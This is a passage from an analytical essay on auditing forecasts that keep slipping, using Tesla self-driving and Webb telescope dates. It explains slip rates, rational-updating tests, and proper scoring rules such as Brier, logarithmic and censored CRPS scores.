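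But the second quarter ends in June. If the target date is 30 June 2027, the predicted date moved by only nine and a half years, so the slip rate is 0.88. The horizon falls to about eight months, and the projected arrival is 2032. A six-month change in the target date therefore changes the projected arrival by ten years.

The choice of starting point can matter just as much. All the rows below end with the October 2026 forecast, read as 30 June 2027:

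| Starting forecast by Musk | Years the date moved | Years elapsed | Slip rate | Projected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014, for the end of 2023 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 0.29 | Fall of 2027 |
| December 2015, for the end of 2017 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 0.88 | 2032 |
| March 2018, for the end of 2019 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 0.87 | 2032 |
| May 2023, for the end of 2023 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 1.02 | None |

A defender of Tesla could start in October 2014 and conclude that the company has almost achieved self-driving, while a critic could start in May 2023 and conclude that it is getting no closer. The 2014 row is the weakest because its date comes from a headline. In the other three rows, the predicted date has moved by 10 to 12 months for every year that has passed. This rate is more reliable than any of the projected arrival dates.

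The month of a forecast can also distort the result. Musk's "next year" forecasts of March 2018 and December 2026 give a slip rate of about 0.92 and a projected arrival in late 2039. If he says "by the end of next year" again in March 2027, his predicted date will be the end of 2028, the slip rate since March 2018 will be exactly 1, and there will be no projected arrival date. An auditor can avoid this distortion by comparing forecasts made at the same time of year.

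### How the wording hides slippage

Someone who says "in two years" every year has a slip rate of 1, but listeners may never notice a missed deadline. The phrase doesn't name a calendar date, and by the time two years are up, the forecaster has repeated the prediction.

A shorter horizon can be just as misleading, because it sounds like steady progress. Suppose an expert says "ten years" in 2015 and "five years" in 2025. Her horizon has halved, but her predicted date has moved from 2025 to 2030, a slip rate of 0.5. If the date keeps slipping at that rate, the wait from 2025 will be ten years, as long as the one she announced in 2015. An auditor can calculate the slip rate directly from fixed-horizon wording by dividing the reduction in the horizon by the years elapsed and subtracting the result from 1, which here gives 1 − 5/10 = 0.5.

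Fixed-date wording makes each miss obvious, but it can make a long delay look like several short ones. After June 2018, NASA moved the Webb telescope's launch six times:

| Announced | New launch date | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 31 October 2021 | 215 days |
| June 2021 | Mid-November 2021 at the earliest | About 15 days |
| September 2021 | 18 December 2021 | About 33 days |
| 22 November 2021 | 22 December 2021 | 4 days |
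| 15 December 2021 | 24 December 2021 | 2 days |
| 21 December 2021 | 25 December 2021 | 1 day |

The average move was 45 days, but anyone who had planned around the June 2018 date waited an extra 270 days. The three moves of a few days each lower the average without making the earlier forecasts more accurate. Counting each move as a separate error will therefore make a forecaster who revises often seem more accurate to an auditor.

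The same thing happens with Musk's "this year" forecasts from 2020 to 2023. Taken alone, each was a miss followed by a new date about a year later. But his 2015 forecast, which set a target of the end of 2017, is now almost nine years overdue, and an auditor will see that delay only by keeping the 2015 forecast in the series.

The moves in a series of predicted dates add up to the time between the first date and the last, so an auditor should report that total instead of the average move. The total depends on which date counts as the first. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021) puts the telescope's delay at 88 months, measured from the schedule NASA adopted in 2009. By then the planned launch had already moved from 2007 to 2014, so counting from 2007 roughly doubles the delay.

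### How a smaller event hides slippage

A forecaster can also keep the date but promise less, and the line stays flat because the chart shows only dates. BMW kept 2021 for its new model but reduced the level of automation. Musk kept his deadline of the end of 2025 but cut the target from half the US population to 8–10 metropolitan areas.

A later forecast sometimes shows how much slippage the smaller event hid. In January 2026 Musk expected fully autonomous cars in a quarter to a half of the US by the end of that year. The upper end of that range is close to his July 2025 target for the end of 2025. The date for reaching about half the country had therefore slipped by a year in about six months, a slip rate of about 1.9. A chart joining the July and October 2025 forecasts would have shown a slip rate of zero.

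A company can also meet a date with an event that is worth much less to the customer. As Dow pointed out in October 2026, a buyer who received a Cybercab by the end of the year wouldn't be able to use it, because the car has no steering wheel or pedals and Tesla doesn't plan to bring unsupervised driving to customers' cars until 2027. If the event is "Tesla delivers a Cybercab to a customer", the line could reach the diagonal in December 2026, but if it is "a customer rides in their own Cybercab", the line can't get there until Tesla releases the software.

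Tesla's slip rate also compares forecasts of two different events. The 2015 forecast was for complete autonomy, while the October 2026 forecast covers only driving inside robotaxi zones, so the rate understates the slippage. Musk's December 2026 forecast of unsupervised driving everywhere on Earth by the end of 2027 is closer to what he promised in 2015, and using it as the end point raises the slip rate from 0.88 to 0.91.

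Changing the event can exaggerate slippage as well, as the new wording in McKinsey's later surveys may have done.

The remedy is to draw a separate line for each event. When a forecaster changes the event, the auditor ends the old line, starts a new one, and looks for a new date for the original event. If there isn't one, the auditor should record "no current date" instead of extending the old line. On its October 2026 earnings call, Tesla skipped the question about upgrading cars with the older Hardware 3 computer, and according to Lambert, nobody mentioned the older hardware at all. So the forecast for the second quarter of 2027 gives the owners of those cars no date for unsupervised driving.

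## When moving the date is reasonable and when it is not

Even a forecaster who handles the evidence perfectly might have to move a date later every year, and for some events they should move it by more than a year each time. A slip rate near 1 therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster is unreasonable. An auditor has to look at what the forecaster believed about the event and how confident they said they were.

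### Waiting without getting closer

The best defense of a rolling horizon relies on the *hazard rate*, the chance that an event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard rate is constant and the forecaster knows it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies this model to AI systems that fail partway through long tasks, and compares the model to radioactive decay. An old atom is no closer to decaying than a new one of the same kind, so its half-life, the time in which it has a 50% chance of decaying, stays the same for as long as it survives.

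If an event has the same chance of happening every year, about 13%, the median wait for it is five years. After a year in which it doesn't happen, the median wait is still five years, so a forecaster can correctly say "five years away" every year. The forecast date then moves one year later for each year that passes, which is a slip rate of exactly 1.

A forecaster who relies on this defense must also accept two other waiting times. With a constant hazard rate, an event has a 20% chance of happening within about a third of the median wait and a 75% chance of happening within twice the median wait. If the median is five years, those times are about 19 months and ten years. Someone who suspects that "five years" is only a habit can ask the forecaster for the 20% and 75% waiting times and check whether they match.

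Usually nobody knows the hazard rate, and then every quiet year is evidence that it is low. Suppose the forecaster describes their uncertainty with a gamma distribution, a standard choice for unknown rates, with shape 1 and rate 5 years. This is like having already seen the event once in five years of watching. The chance that nothing happens in the next *t* years is then

5 ÷ (5 + *t*)

This equals one-half when *t* is 5, so the median wait is five years at the start. After five uneventful years, both 5s in the formula become 10s and the median wait is ten years. The predicted date has moved from year 5 to year 15, a slip rate of 2, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

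The date moves less if the forecaster starts with firmer views. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives the example of an event with an initial 1 in 100 chance of happening each year. After 100 years without it, a forecaster with weak initial views should lower the yearly chance to 1 in 200, but one with views ten times as firm should lower it only to 1 in 110.

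*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) also describes searches in which each failure raises the chance that the next try succeeds but lowers the chance of ever succeeding. For example, engineers might have six possible approaches to a problem and test one a year. Each approach has a 15% chance of being the one that works, and there is a 10% chance that none of them does. After five failures, the chance that the next approach works has risen from 15% to 60%, while the chance of any success has fallen from 90% to 60%. The engineers' median date has slipped from year 4 to year 6, even though it is now one year away instead of four.

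| What the forecaster believes | Median wait at the start | Median wait after five uneventful years | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard rate is constant and known | 5 years | 5 years | 1 |
| The hazard rate is constant but unknown (shape 1) | 5 years | 10 years | 2 |
| The same, with firmer initial views (shape 10) | 5 years | 5.4 years | 1.07 |
| One of six approaches will probably work | 4 years | 1 year | 0.4 |

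Tesla's slip rates of about 0.9 are within this range, so they don't show that Musk's revisions were unreasonable. But in the constant-rate models, years of work bring the event no closer, so a company can't use them to defend its revised dates while telling investors that it has nearly reached its goal. As Epoch AI points out, such a model also makes little sense when people know what fraction of the work they have done.

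### Why a pending event shows only delays

Forecast dates can seem to slip consistently because an auditor is looking only at events that haven't happened yet. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening each year until it does. On average it arrives in year 2. By the end of year 1, there is a 50% chance that it has already happened, a year earlier than the average. If it hasn't, the average date is now year 3. These two moves cancel out, so the forecaster had no reason at the start to expect the date to move in either direction. But an auditor who looks only at pending events misses the early arrivals and sees only the move from year 2 to year 3.

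An auditor who studies only the driverless cars that have not arrived has the same problem. A fairer sample would include every event of a given kind that people forecast in the same years, including both Waymo's new cities and Tesla's customer-owned cars. If the forecasters were unbiased, early arrivals should roughly balance the delays. They don't in the Tesla record, though this is probably partly because its compilers preferred to list failures.

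### Multiplying the chances of a miss

The simplest test takes forecasters at their word. For each forecast, the auditor writes down the chance of a miss that the forecaster's own confidence implied, and then multiplies those chances together. For ten yearly forecasts that all failed, the results are:

| Stated chance that the event happens each year | Chance of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 11% |
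| 50% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 billion |

Ten misses are unremarkable for a forecaster who gave each date a 20% chance, but practically impossible for one who gave 90%, unless the stated confidence was wrong.

This calculation doesn't require the misses to be independent, and they clearly aren't when one unsolved problem can cause all of them. The chance of two misses is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second *given that the first has happened*. A forecaster making the second forecast already knows about the first miss, so the stated probability should take it into account. Epoch AI calculates the chance that nobody builds human-level AI by 2036 in the same way, multiplying together each year's chance of failure given failure in every earlier year.

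The test also works when a forecaster's confidence changes with the news. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets everything on a miss each time, at the odds implied by the forecaster's probability. If the forecaster says 50% each time, each miss doubles the money, and ten misses turn it into $1,024. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, all the bets are fair and the gambler's average wealth stays at $1. The chance of reaching $1,024 therefore can't be more than 1 in 1,024, whatever causes the misses.

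A forecaster who suspects a hidden obstacle can pass the test by lowering the stated chance of success after each miss. The forecaster with the gamma distribution does this automatically. Their chance of a miss is 5/6 in the first year, 6/7 in the second and 14/15 in the tenth. The chance of ten misses in a row is the product of the ten yearly chances, which is one in three, so that outcome should not surprise this forecaster.

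The same arithmetic shows that a short rolling horizon is much harder to defend than a long one. If someone gives the same median wait throughout ten uneventful years, the chance of such a run is:

| What the forecaster kept saying | Chance of ten uneventful years |
|---|---|
| "Even odds within 20 years" | 71% |
| "Even odds within five years" | 1 in 4 |
| "Even odds within two years" | 1 in 32 |
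| "Even odds within one year" | 1 in 1,024 |

If Musk had consistently given even odds that complete autonomy would arrive within two years, his forecasts from December 2015 to October 2026 would have implied only about a 1 in 42 chance of it not arriving in that period. Many of his forecasts had shorter horizons, and he usually expressed more confidence than even odds.

It is hard to be more precise because he usually expressed his confidence in words. If the phrases he used in his forecasts for 2020, 2021 and 2023 meant 80%, 90% and 60%, the chance of missing all three was 1 in 125. If each meant only 60%, it was about 1 in 16. These figures are only illustrations. The test can be used on three different events, but not if an auditor chose the forecasts because they failed.

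Of the three tests described here, this one can show the most from a single person's record, if the person gave probabilities and made each forecast after the previous deadline. It can show that the stated confidence was too high, but not why, and it can't detect excessive caution. It is also slow when horizons are long, because someone who always gives even odds within 20 years will complete only two separate forecasts in 40 years. A record that mixes hits and misses needs a scoring rule instead, because the gambler would lose everything on a single hit.

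### Whether earlier revisions predict the next one

Economists usually test forecasters by looking at their revisions. Suppose a forecaster cuts a growth forecast in March, and readers can tell from that cut alone that another will follow in April. The forecaster should have made the whole cut in March.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this idea into a formal test. Forecasts are *weakly efficient* if neither their revisions nor their errors are correlated with earlier revisions. The usual way to check is to fit this equation to a series of forecasts of the same number:

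revision = *a* + *b* × (previous revision) + error

For an efficient forecaster, *b* is zero. If *b* is positive, a move in one direction tends to precede another in the same direction. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of them showed a positive correlation. (His terminology can confuse readers of this record. In the 1985 working paper, "fixed-horizon" refers to repeated forecasts of one event and "rolling-horizon" to forecasts of different events.)

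Forecasters may revise their predictions slowly because they dislike looking inconsistent. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 and concluded that forecasters were slow to process news and seemed to avoid large, rapid changes. According to Goodwin and Tian (2017), in *A State Space Approach to Evaluate Multi-horizon Forecasts*, Nordhaus also discussed forecasters who might want a reputation for stability. Such forecasters would announce bad news a little at a time.

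Later results were more mixed. Most series contain only a few revisions, so Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, pooled forecasts of several events. *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions* (Franses, Chang and McAleer, 2011) compares his results with others. His average estimate of *b* was −0.41 for one British institute's growth forecasts, which means that the forecasters tended to partly reverse their last move. Another study's average was 0.40 for official US forecasts of the corn crop.

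The comparison also includes two studies of growth forecasts from the same survey company, Consensus Economics. For individual forecasters, *b* was close to zero (0.09), but for the average of all forecasters it was 0.31. Averaging can create a correlation that no individual shows. If half of the group reacts to bad news in March and the other half in April, the average falls in both months even though each person revised only once. Averaging could also explain part of the gradual slippage in McKinsey's surveys.

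Franses and colleagues warn that the sign of *b* doesn't show what a forecaster is doing wrong, because different combinations of under-reaction and over-reaction can produce the same value. Sometimes the forecaster may be doing nothing wrong. In *Lumpy Forecasts*, Baley and Turén (2024) studied professional forecasters of US inflation, about 100 each year. They found that the forecasters changed their forecasts in only about 43% of months, although new inflation figures came out every month, and that the changes were usually large. In a related test of whether revisions predict errors, these forecasters appear to over-react. But Baley and Turén reproduce that result with a model of rational forecasters who want to stay near the average forecast and are penalized for each revision. A published forecast can therefore be out of date even when the forecaster's private belief isn't, as may have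 happened with NASA's launch dates for the Webb telescope.

Forecasters may also have reasons to publish a date other than the one they think most likely. Clements considers people who lose more from an error in one direction than the other. A chief executive might gain investors and customers from an early date and lose little when it passes. Readers could then predict the postponements, but these would result from the executive's incentives rather than a failure to understand the evidence.

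*Professional Forecasters and January* (Franses, 2019) found a pattern much like announcing a new "this year" target every January. It used forecasts of the next calendar year's growth in 13 countries and regions. The forecasters suddenly became more optimistic each January, when they moved on to a new target year, and their January forecasts had errors about 15% larger on average. The forecasts showed almost no sign of inefficiency when treated as one continuous series, but when the January changes were left out, *b* was positive and statistically significant in 12 of the 13 cases. This is another reason to keep a separate series for each event.

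Nordhaus's test needs adapting before it can be applied to arrival dates, because it was designed for numbers that everyone will learn on a known day, such as growth in 2027. If an event has a constant hazard rate, its predicted date moves exactly one year later each year it doesn't happen. Anyone can predict that revision, but the forecaster is still right. Forecasters deserve criticism when outsiders can reliably predict that the car won't arrive this year and the forecasters don't take this into account, not merely because the date will move if it doesn't arrive.

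An auditor can solve the problem by pooling many events and counting each event's arrival as a final revision. The auditor can learn almost nothing by applying this test to a single forecaster's series, which may have only three or four revisions, even if they were all in the same direction.

### How far a probability should move

The last test applies to someone who repeatedly gives the probability of one event, such as "driverless taxis in this city by the end of 2027". Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who change their minds should, on average, become more certain as a result. They use two measures:

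- *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in the probability.
- *Uncertainty* is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current probability. It is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

For an ideal forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the probability goes from *p* to *q* in one step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). An ideal forecaster's next probability equals the current one on average, because any expected change should already be in the forecast. So *p* − *q* averages zero, and so does the whole expression.

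Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and the probability of getting two heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The average of 1/16 and 5/16 is 3/16, as the rule requires.

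Here are two invented forecasters whose event failed to happen by the deadline:

| Successive probabilities | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.18 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0 + 0 + 0.81 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |

The first forecaster was too optimistic at the start but adjusted as the deadline approached, so the total movement in the forecasts nearly matches the total fall in uncertainty. The second ignored the approaching deadline until it passed, and the movement was nine times the fall in uncertainty.

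Even the second series isn't enough to show that a forecaster is at fault. The two quantities have to match only on average, and someone who correctly says 90% will still miss one time in ten. Under Augenblick and Rabin's bounds, a single series starting at 90% would need movement above 1.64 to fail at the usual 5% level. They recommend their main test only when total movement across all the series is at least 3. Four series like the second would reach 3.24, but they shouldn't all be about the same technology in the same years, because one setback could cause all four misses.

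A single series of forecasts can never show that a forecaster moved too little. Suppose an event has the same chance of happening each week, and even odds of happening within 100 weeks. If it doesn't happen, an ideal forecaster lowers the probability that it will happen by week 100 slightly every week, from 50% to zero. The total movement, measured as the sum of the squared weekly changes, is only about 0.003, compared with an initial uncertainty of 0.25. This steady decline is the right response even though it looks like stubbornness, and it happens half the time.

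The test doesn't work on a list of dates alone either. Augenblick and Rabin prove that an ideal forecaster would be likely to produce any given series of average forecasts, however erratic, in some situation. To test dates, an auditor also needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was at the start. The expected sum of the squared moves should equal the forecaster's initial variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If an average date slips by one year ten times, the squared moves add up to 10. That is more than expected if the initial standard deviation was two years (a variance of 4), but far less than expected if it was ten years (a variance of 100).

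With enough data, the method can reveal real flaws. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who gave nearly 600,000 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Those whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to show excess movement in the second half, so this seems to be a lasting trait. A baseball website's algorithm moved its probabilities about 7% too little.

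However, the test can fail to detect excessive optimism from the beginning, which is the most common complaint about self-driving forecasts. In simulations with forecasters who started at 60% when the right answer was 50% but then updated correctly, it caught the error no more often than chance would, even with 100 series. Multiplying the chances of a miss catches that kind of optimism better.

An auditor could test Musk's 99% forecast of December 2026 on its own. Its deadline is still a year away, so nobody can say the auditor chose it because it failed. If Musk stays at 99% until the deadline passes and he misses it, the movement will be 0.98, against an initial uncertainty of 0.0099. If he lowers the probability in stages during 2027 and then misses the deadline, the movement will be smaller, but he will still have originally put the chance of a miss at 1 in 100.

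## Scoring a forecaster who keeps resetting the target

An auditor who has tested whether a forecaster's revisions were reasonable still needs a score to measure how accurate the forecasts were. When someone has given ten dates for one event, it isn't obvious which to score.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose an event happens in December of the tenth year. Ana predicts "this year" every January for ten years, while Ben predicts it only in the first January. Ben ranks higher if we count misses, because he has one and Ana has nine. Ana ranks higher if we score only each person's last forecast, because hers is correct and Ben's is nine years early.

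### Counting hits and misses

Counting needs no probabilities, and anyone can check the result. It is a reasonable place to start if a forecaster has made many separate yes-or-no claims.

This scoring method rewards vague wording, though. Waymo's prediction of "up to 20,000" cars could not fail, and "2026 or later" in McKinsey's survey could fail only if the event happened before 2026. The method also ignores the size of a miss. Honda's Level 3 car was three months late and BMW's fully automated car never appeared, but each counts as one miss.

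A single unsolved problem may have caused all nine of Ana's misses, so treating them as nine separate facts about her judgment could count the same failure repeatedly. Multiplying the chances of a miss avoids this double counting. An auditor can also count events instead of statements, but then Ana and Ben have the same record for an event that neither foresaw, and the record omits the resets.

Forecasting sites face a similar problem with related questions. On Metaculus, where thousands of people give probabilities for future events, organizers can reduce a question's weight in a tournament if it is highly correlated with others, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. When the site tried ranking people by their average score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. It now adds imaginary questions with a score of zero until everyone has at least 40. A long series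 of forecasts about one car would count as only one question toward that minimum.

### Scoring only the last forecast

The last forecast draws on the most evidence, so it is the one to use for planning. But scoring forecasters on their last forecast favors whoever resets most often. NASA's final launch date for the Webb telescope, announced four days ahead, was exactly right, but that doesn't show how accurate its 2011 and 2018 forecasts were.

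An auditor has to choose the scoring days by the calendar, before knowing when the event will arrive. If the auditor instead scored everyone on the forecast they held two years before the event, someone who had said "two years away" every day for decades would get a perfect score.

### Scoring the standing forecast over the whole wait

An auditor can instead score every day of the wait, using whatever forecast was standing on that day. Suppose someone says "one year away" throughout a ten-year wait. After *t* years, the predicted date is year *t* + 1, so the error is the distance between *t* + 1 and 10:

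- From the start to year 9, the error falls steadily from nine years to zero. Those errors add up to 9 × 9 ÷ 2 = 40.5.
- From year 9 to year 10, it rises from zero to one year, which adds 1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5.
- The total is 41, and 41 ÷ 10 = 4.1 years.

The forecaster was wrong by 4.1 years on average, even though any forecast from the final year was off by less than one year. If the forecaster makes forecasts only on the first day of each year, the errors are 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 0 years, which average 4.5.

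The same calculation gives a benchmark score for a naive forecaster who always says "*h* years away". This forecast requires no knowledge of the subject, so an expert should be able to do better. For a wait of *W* years, the naive forecaster's average error is ((*W* − *h*)² + *h*²) ÷ (2*W*) if *h* is at most *W*, and *h* − *W*/2 if *h* is greater.

| The naive forecaster always says | Average error in a 3-year wait | Average error in a 10-year wait |
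|---|---|---|
| "One year away" | 0.8 years | 4.1 years |
| "Two years away" | 0.8 years | 3.4 years |
| "Five years away" | 3.5 years | 2.5 years |
| "Ten years away" | 8.5 years | 5.0 years |

With hindsight, the best *h* is half the wait. Nobody knows the wait beforehand, so the auditor must set *h* before looking at the outcome, for example at the industry's typical horizon at the time.

This method shows the effect of constant resetting better than the first two, but it needs an arrival date, so it can't score an event that hasn't happened yet. It also gives "maybe next year" and "next year for sure" the same score.

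### A ladder of yes-or-no questions

To account for the forecaster's confidence, an auditor can split a date forecast into yearly questions, asking whether the event will have happened by the end of 2021, by the end of 2022, and so on. The forecaster gives a probability for each.

Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters can expect their best score when they report what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if no other report does as well (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). The obvious score for a rung, the probability given to whatever turned out to be true, is not proper because it encourages people to exaggerate. In Metaculus's example of rolling a six with a fair die, someone who honestly says 17% scores 0.72 on average, while someone who says 5% scores 0.80.

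The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. Here are two invented forecasters who filled in a ladder in 2018 for an event that arrived in June 2024:

| By the end of | Outcome | Early forecaster | Brier score | Late forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | No | 60% | 0.36 | 10% | 0.01 |
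| 2022 | No | 70% | 0.49 | 20% | 0.04 |
| 2023 | No | 80% | 0.64 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 2024 | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.36 |
| 2025 | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 1.51 | | 0.75 |

Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 1.25, which is better than the early forecaster did. The ladder measures how wrong a forecast was, but errors on its five rungs aren't independent, because the arrival date of a single event settled them all.

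Published Brier scores are not always on the same scale. The *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* of Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, describes a version that adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so a 70% forecast of something that happened scores 0.18 instead of 0.09.

The main alternative is the *logarithmic score*, the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. A perfect score is zero and all others are negative. The early forecaster's total is −3.94 and the late forecaster's is −2.29, so both scoring methods rank these two the same way, but they can produce different rankings. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) compares two forecasts of a football match that Brazil won. One person gave 50% to a Brazil win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, while the other gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The first forecast gets a slightly better Brier score because it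 spread the remaining probability more evenly. The second gets a better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the win.

The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors much more heavily. A forecaster who gives zero probability to what happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. Metaculus chose this score because it is more sensitive at probabilities below 10% or above 90%, which is where many of the most important events fall.

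The Brier score is safer for a record made up of public remarks, because the auditor has to guess what probability a word implies, and that guess shouldn't decide the ranking. Reading "certain" as 99.9% instead of 99% raises the penalty for a miss from 4.6 to 6.9 on the logarithmic scale, but only from 0.98 to almost 1.00 on the Brier scale.

### Forecasts that change while a question is open

Good Judgment Open and Metaculus both keep a forecast active until the user replaces it. Good Judgment Open calculates a Brier score for each day on which a user had an active forecast and averages them. Metaculus weights each score by exactly how long it applied, on a scale where a 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. In its example, a five-day question resolves yes. A user who makes no forecast on the first day, then forecasts 40% on the second, 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth,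 has daily scores of 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27.

Averaging can make a proper score improper if the question closes as soon as the event happens. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, showed this for the rule that Good Judgment Open and related sites were using. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves no after a year. A forecaster gives probability *p* for the first two weeks and zero afterward. If the event happens, those two weeks are the whole average, but if it doesn't, they are only two weeks out of 52. The expected Brier score is

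0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²

This is lowest when *p* is 74%, so someone who believes 10% does best by saying 74%. The distortion can be larger still. By the same reasoning, someone who sees a 1% chance of an event on the first day of a two-year question should say about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86%, apparently because they entered 1 instead of 0.01.)

The remedy is to fix each day's weight in advance. Metaculus does this by averaging scores up to the scheduled closing date and counting every day after an early resolution as zero. In the example, the first two weeks then count for 2/52 whatever happens, and the expected score is lowest at 10%, the honest answer. The Good Judgment Open FAQ, last updated in June 2024, still describes an average over active days, and the site's questions about whether something will happen "before" a date generally close when the event happens.

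Self-driving forecasts are this type of question, since a car can arrive before the deadline but its failure to arrive can only be confirmed at the deadline. The 4.1-year average has the same flaw, because it divides by the length of the wait. An auditor should set a fixed window of, say, ten years and assign a penalty of zero to every day after the arrival.

### Scoring dates directly

A yearly ladder can't tell January from December. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, is in effect a ladder with a rung at every instant:

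CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − *A*(*t*))² d*t*

Here *F*(*t*) is the forecaster's probability that the event has happened by time *t*, and *A*(*t*) is 0 until the event happens and 1 afterward. The penalty accumulates at a rate of *F*² before the event, for expecting it too early, and (1 − *F*)² after it, for expecting it too late. The score is in years, and lower is better.

Suppose the event arrives at the end of 2024. A forecaster who put half the probability on the end of 2020 and half on the end of 2030 gets a CRPS of 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 6 = 2.5 years. Someone who put everything on 2020 gets four years, and someone who put everything on 2030 gets six. With a single date, the CRPS is the number of years the forecast was off. Gneiting points out that this allows single-value forecasts to be compared directly with probabilistic ones.

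On Metaculus, users answer date questions by drawing a probability curve over a range of dates, and their score depends on the logarithm of the curve's height on the date the event happened. The site adds a small constant to every curve so that nobody gets an infinite penalty. If the event hasn't happened by the end of the range, the score depends only on the probability the user put after that date. For instance, a question about when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly resolved as later than 29 March 2022, the end of its range, according to Metaculus' *FAQ*.

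Under this system, a near miss gets no extra credit. If an event arrives in 2024, a curve tightly concentrated on 2023 can score as badly as one centered on 2050. Metaculus considered scores that use the whole curve, as the CRPS does, but users were fairly evenly split in a survey, and it kept the simpler method. An auditor of a forecaster who keeps moving a date wants to know how far the date was from the outcome, so the CRPS suits the job better.

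### Events that have not happened yet

If the event hasn't happened by the day of the audit, the auditor can calculate the CRPS up to that day. *A*(*t*) has been zero throughout, so the penalty so far is *F*² integrated over time. By the end of 2026, a forecaster who put all their probability on the end of 2018 will have a penalty of 8 years. A forecaster who put half on the end of 2018 and half after 2026 will have a penalty of 0.25 × 8 = 2 years.

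| Probability put on the end of 2018, with the rest after 2026 | CRPS by the end of 2026 | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.0 years | Minus infinity |
| 99% | 7.8 years | −4.6 |
| 90% | 6.5 years | −2.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 years | −0.7 |
| 20% | 0.3 years | −0.2 |

This problem is common in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines run, because many patients are still alive when a study ends. Statisticians call those cases *right-censored*. An auditor could easily repeat a mistake found in the survival analysis literature.

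In *Countdown Regression*, Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018) proposed a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for predicting when hospital patients would die. It used the full formula for patients who had died and stopped at the last observation for those still alive. They believed the score was proper, meaning that no forecast could score better on average than the true distribution. In *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) showed that it isn't, with an example in which the true distribution scored 3.9 and a false one scored 1.6, where lower is better.

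For example, a hypothetical forecaster in 2018 thinks there is a 50% chance that an event will happen at the end of 2020 and a 50% chance that it will happen at the end of 2060. The audit is at the end of 2026. If the event happens in 2020, the full formula gives a penalty of 0.25 × 40 = 10 years for the probability left on 2060. If it doesn't, the formula stops at the audit and gives a penalty of 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 years. The average penalty for the honest forecast is therefore 5.75 years. If the forecaster moved the 50% on 2060 to the audit date, the penalty would be 1.5 years in either case.

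The solution is to stop scoring at the same date whether or not the event has happened. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) builds its scores on this principle. The penalty for the honest forecast is then 1.5 years in either case, so the forecaster gains nothing by lying. A shared cut-off also keeps scores finite for forecasters who allow for "never". Without one, the penalty for the delivery-van analyst who gave a 5% chance of no arrival would grow by 0.05² years for every year after the vans arrived, and her full CRPS would be infinite.

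Rindt and colleagues proved that the logarithmic score also works for events that are still pending. If the event has happened, the auditor takes the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the date it happened. If not, the auditor takes the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to its not having happened yet.

Auditors should not fill in the missing arrival date from the forecaster's own predictions. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, extended four standard scores to pending events and proved that they are proper under certain conditions, meaning that no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution. When Jonkers and colleagues tested versions that took the weights they needed from the forecast being scored, the true distribution sometimes came second, and in one simulation it ranked last of five on several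 of the scores.

They also warn that an audit can't judge forecasts for dates after its cut-off, so a 2026 audit can't distinguish someone who expects the event in 2030 from someone who expects it in 2300. It is fair to audit on a date fixed in advance, but a critic who audits a forecaster only when a deadline has just passed is choosing when to stop based on the outcome.

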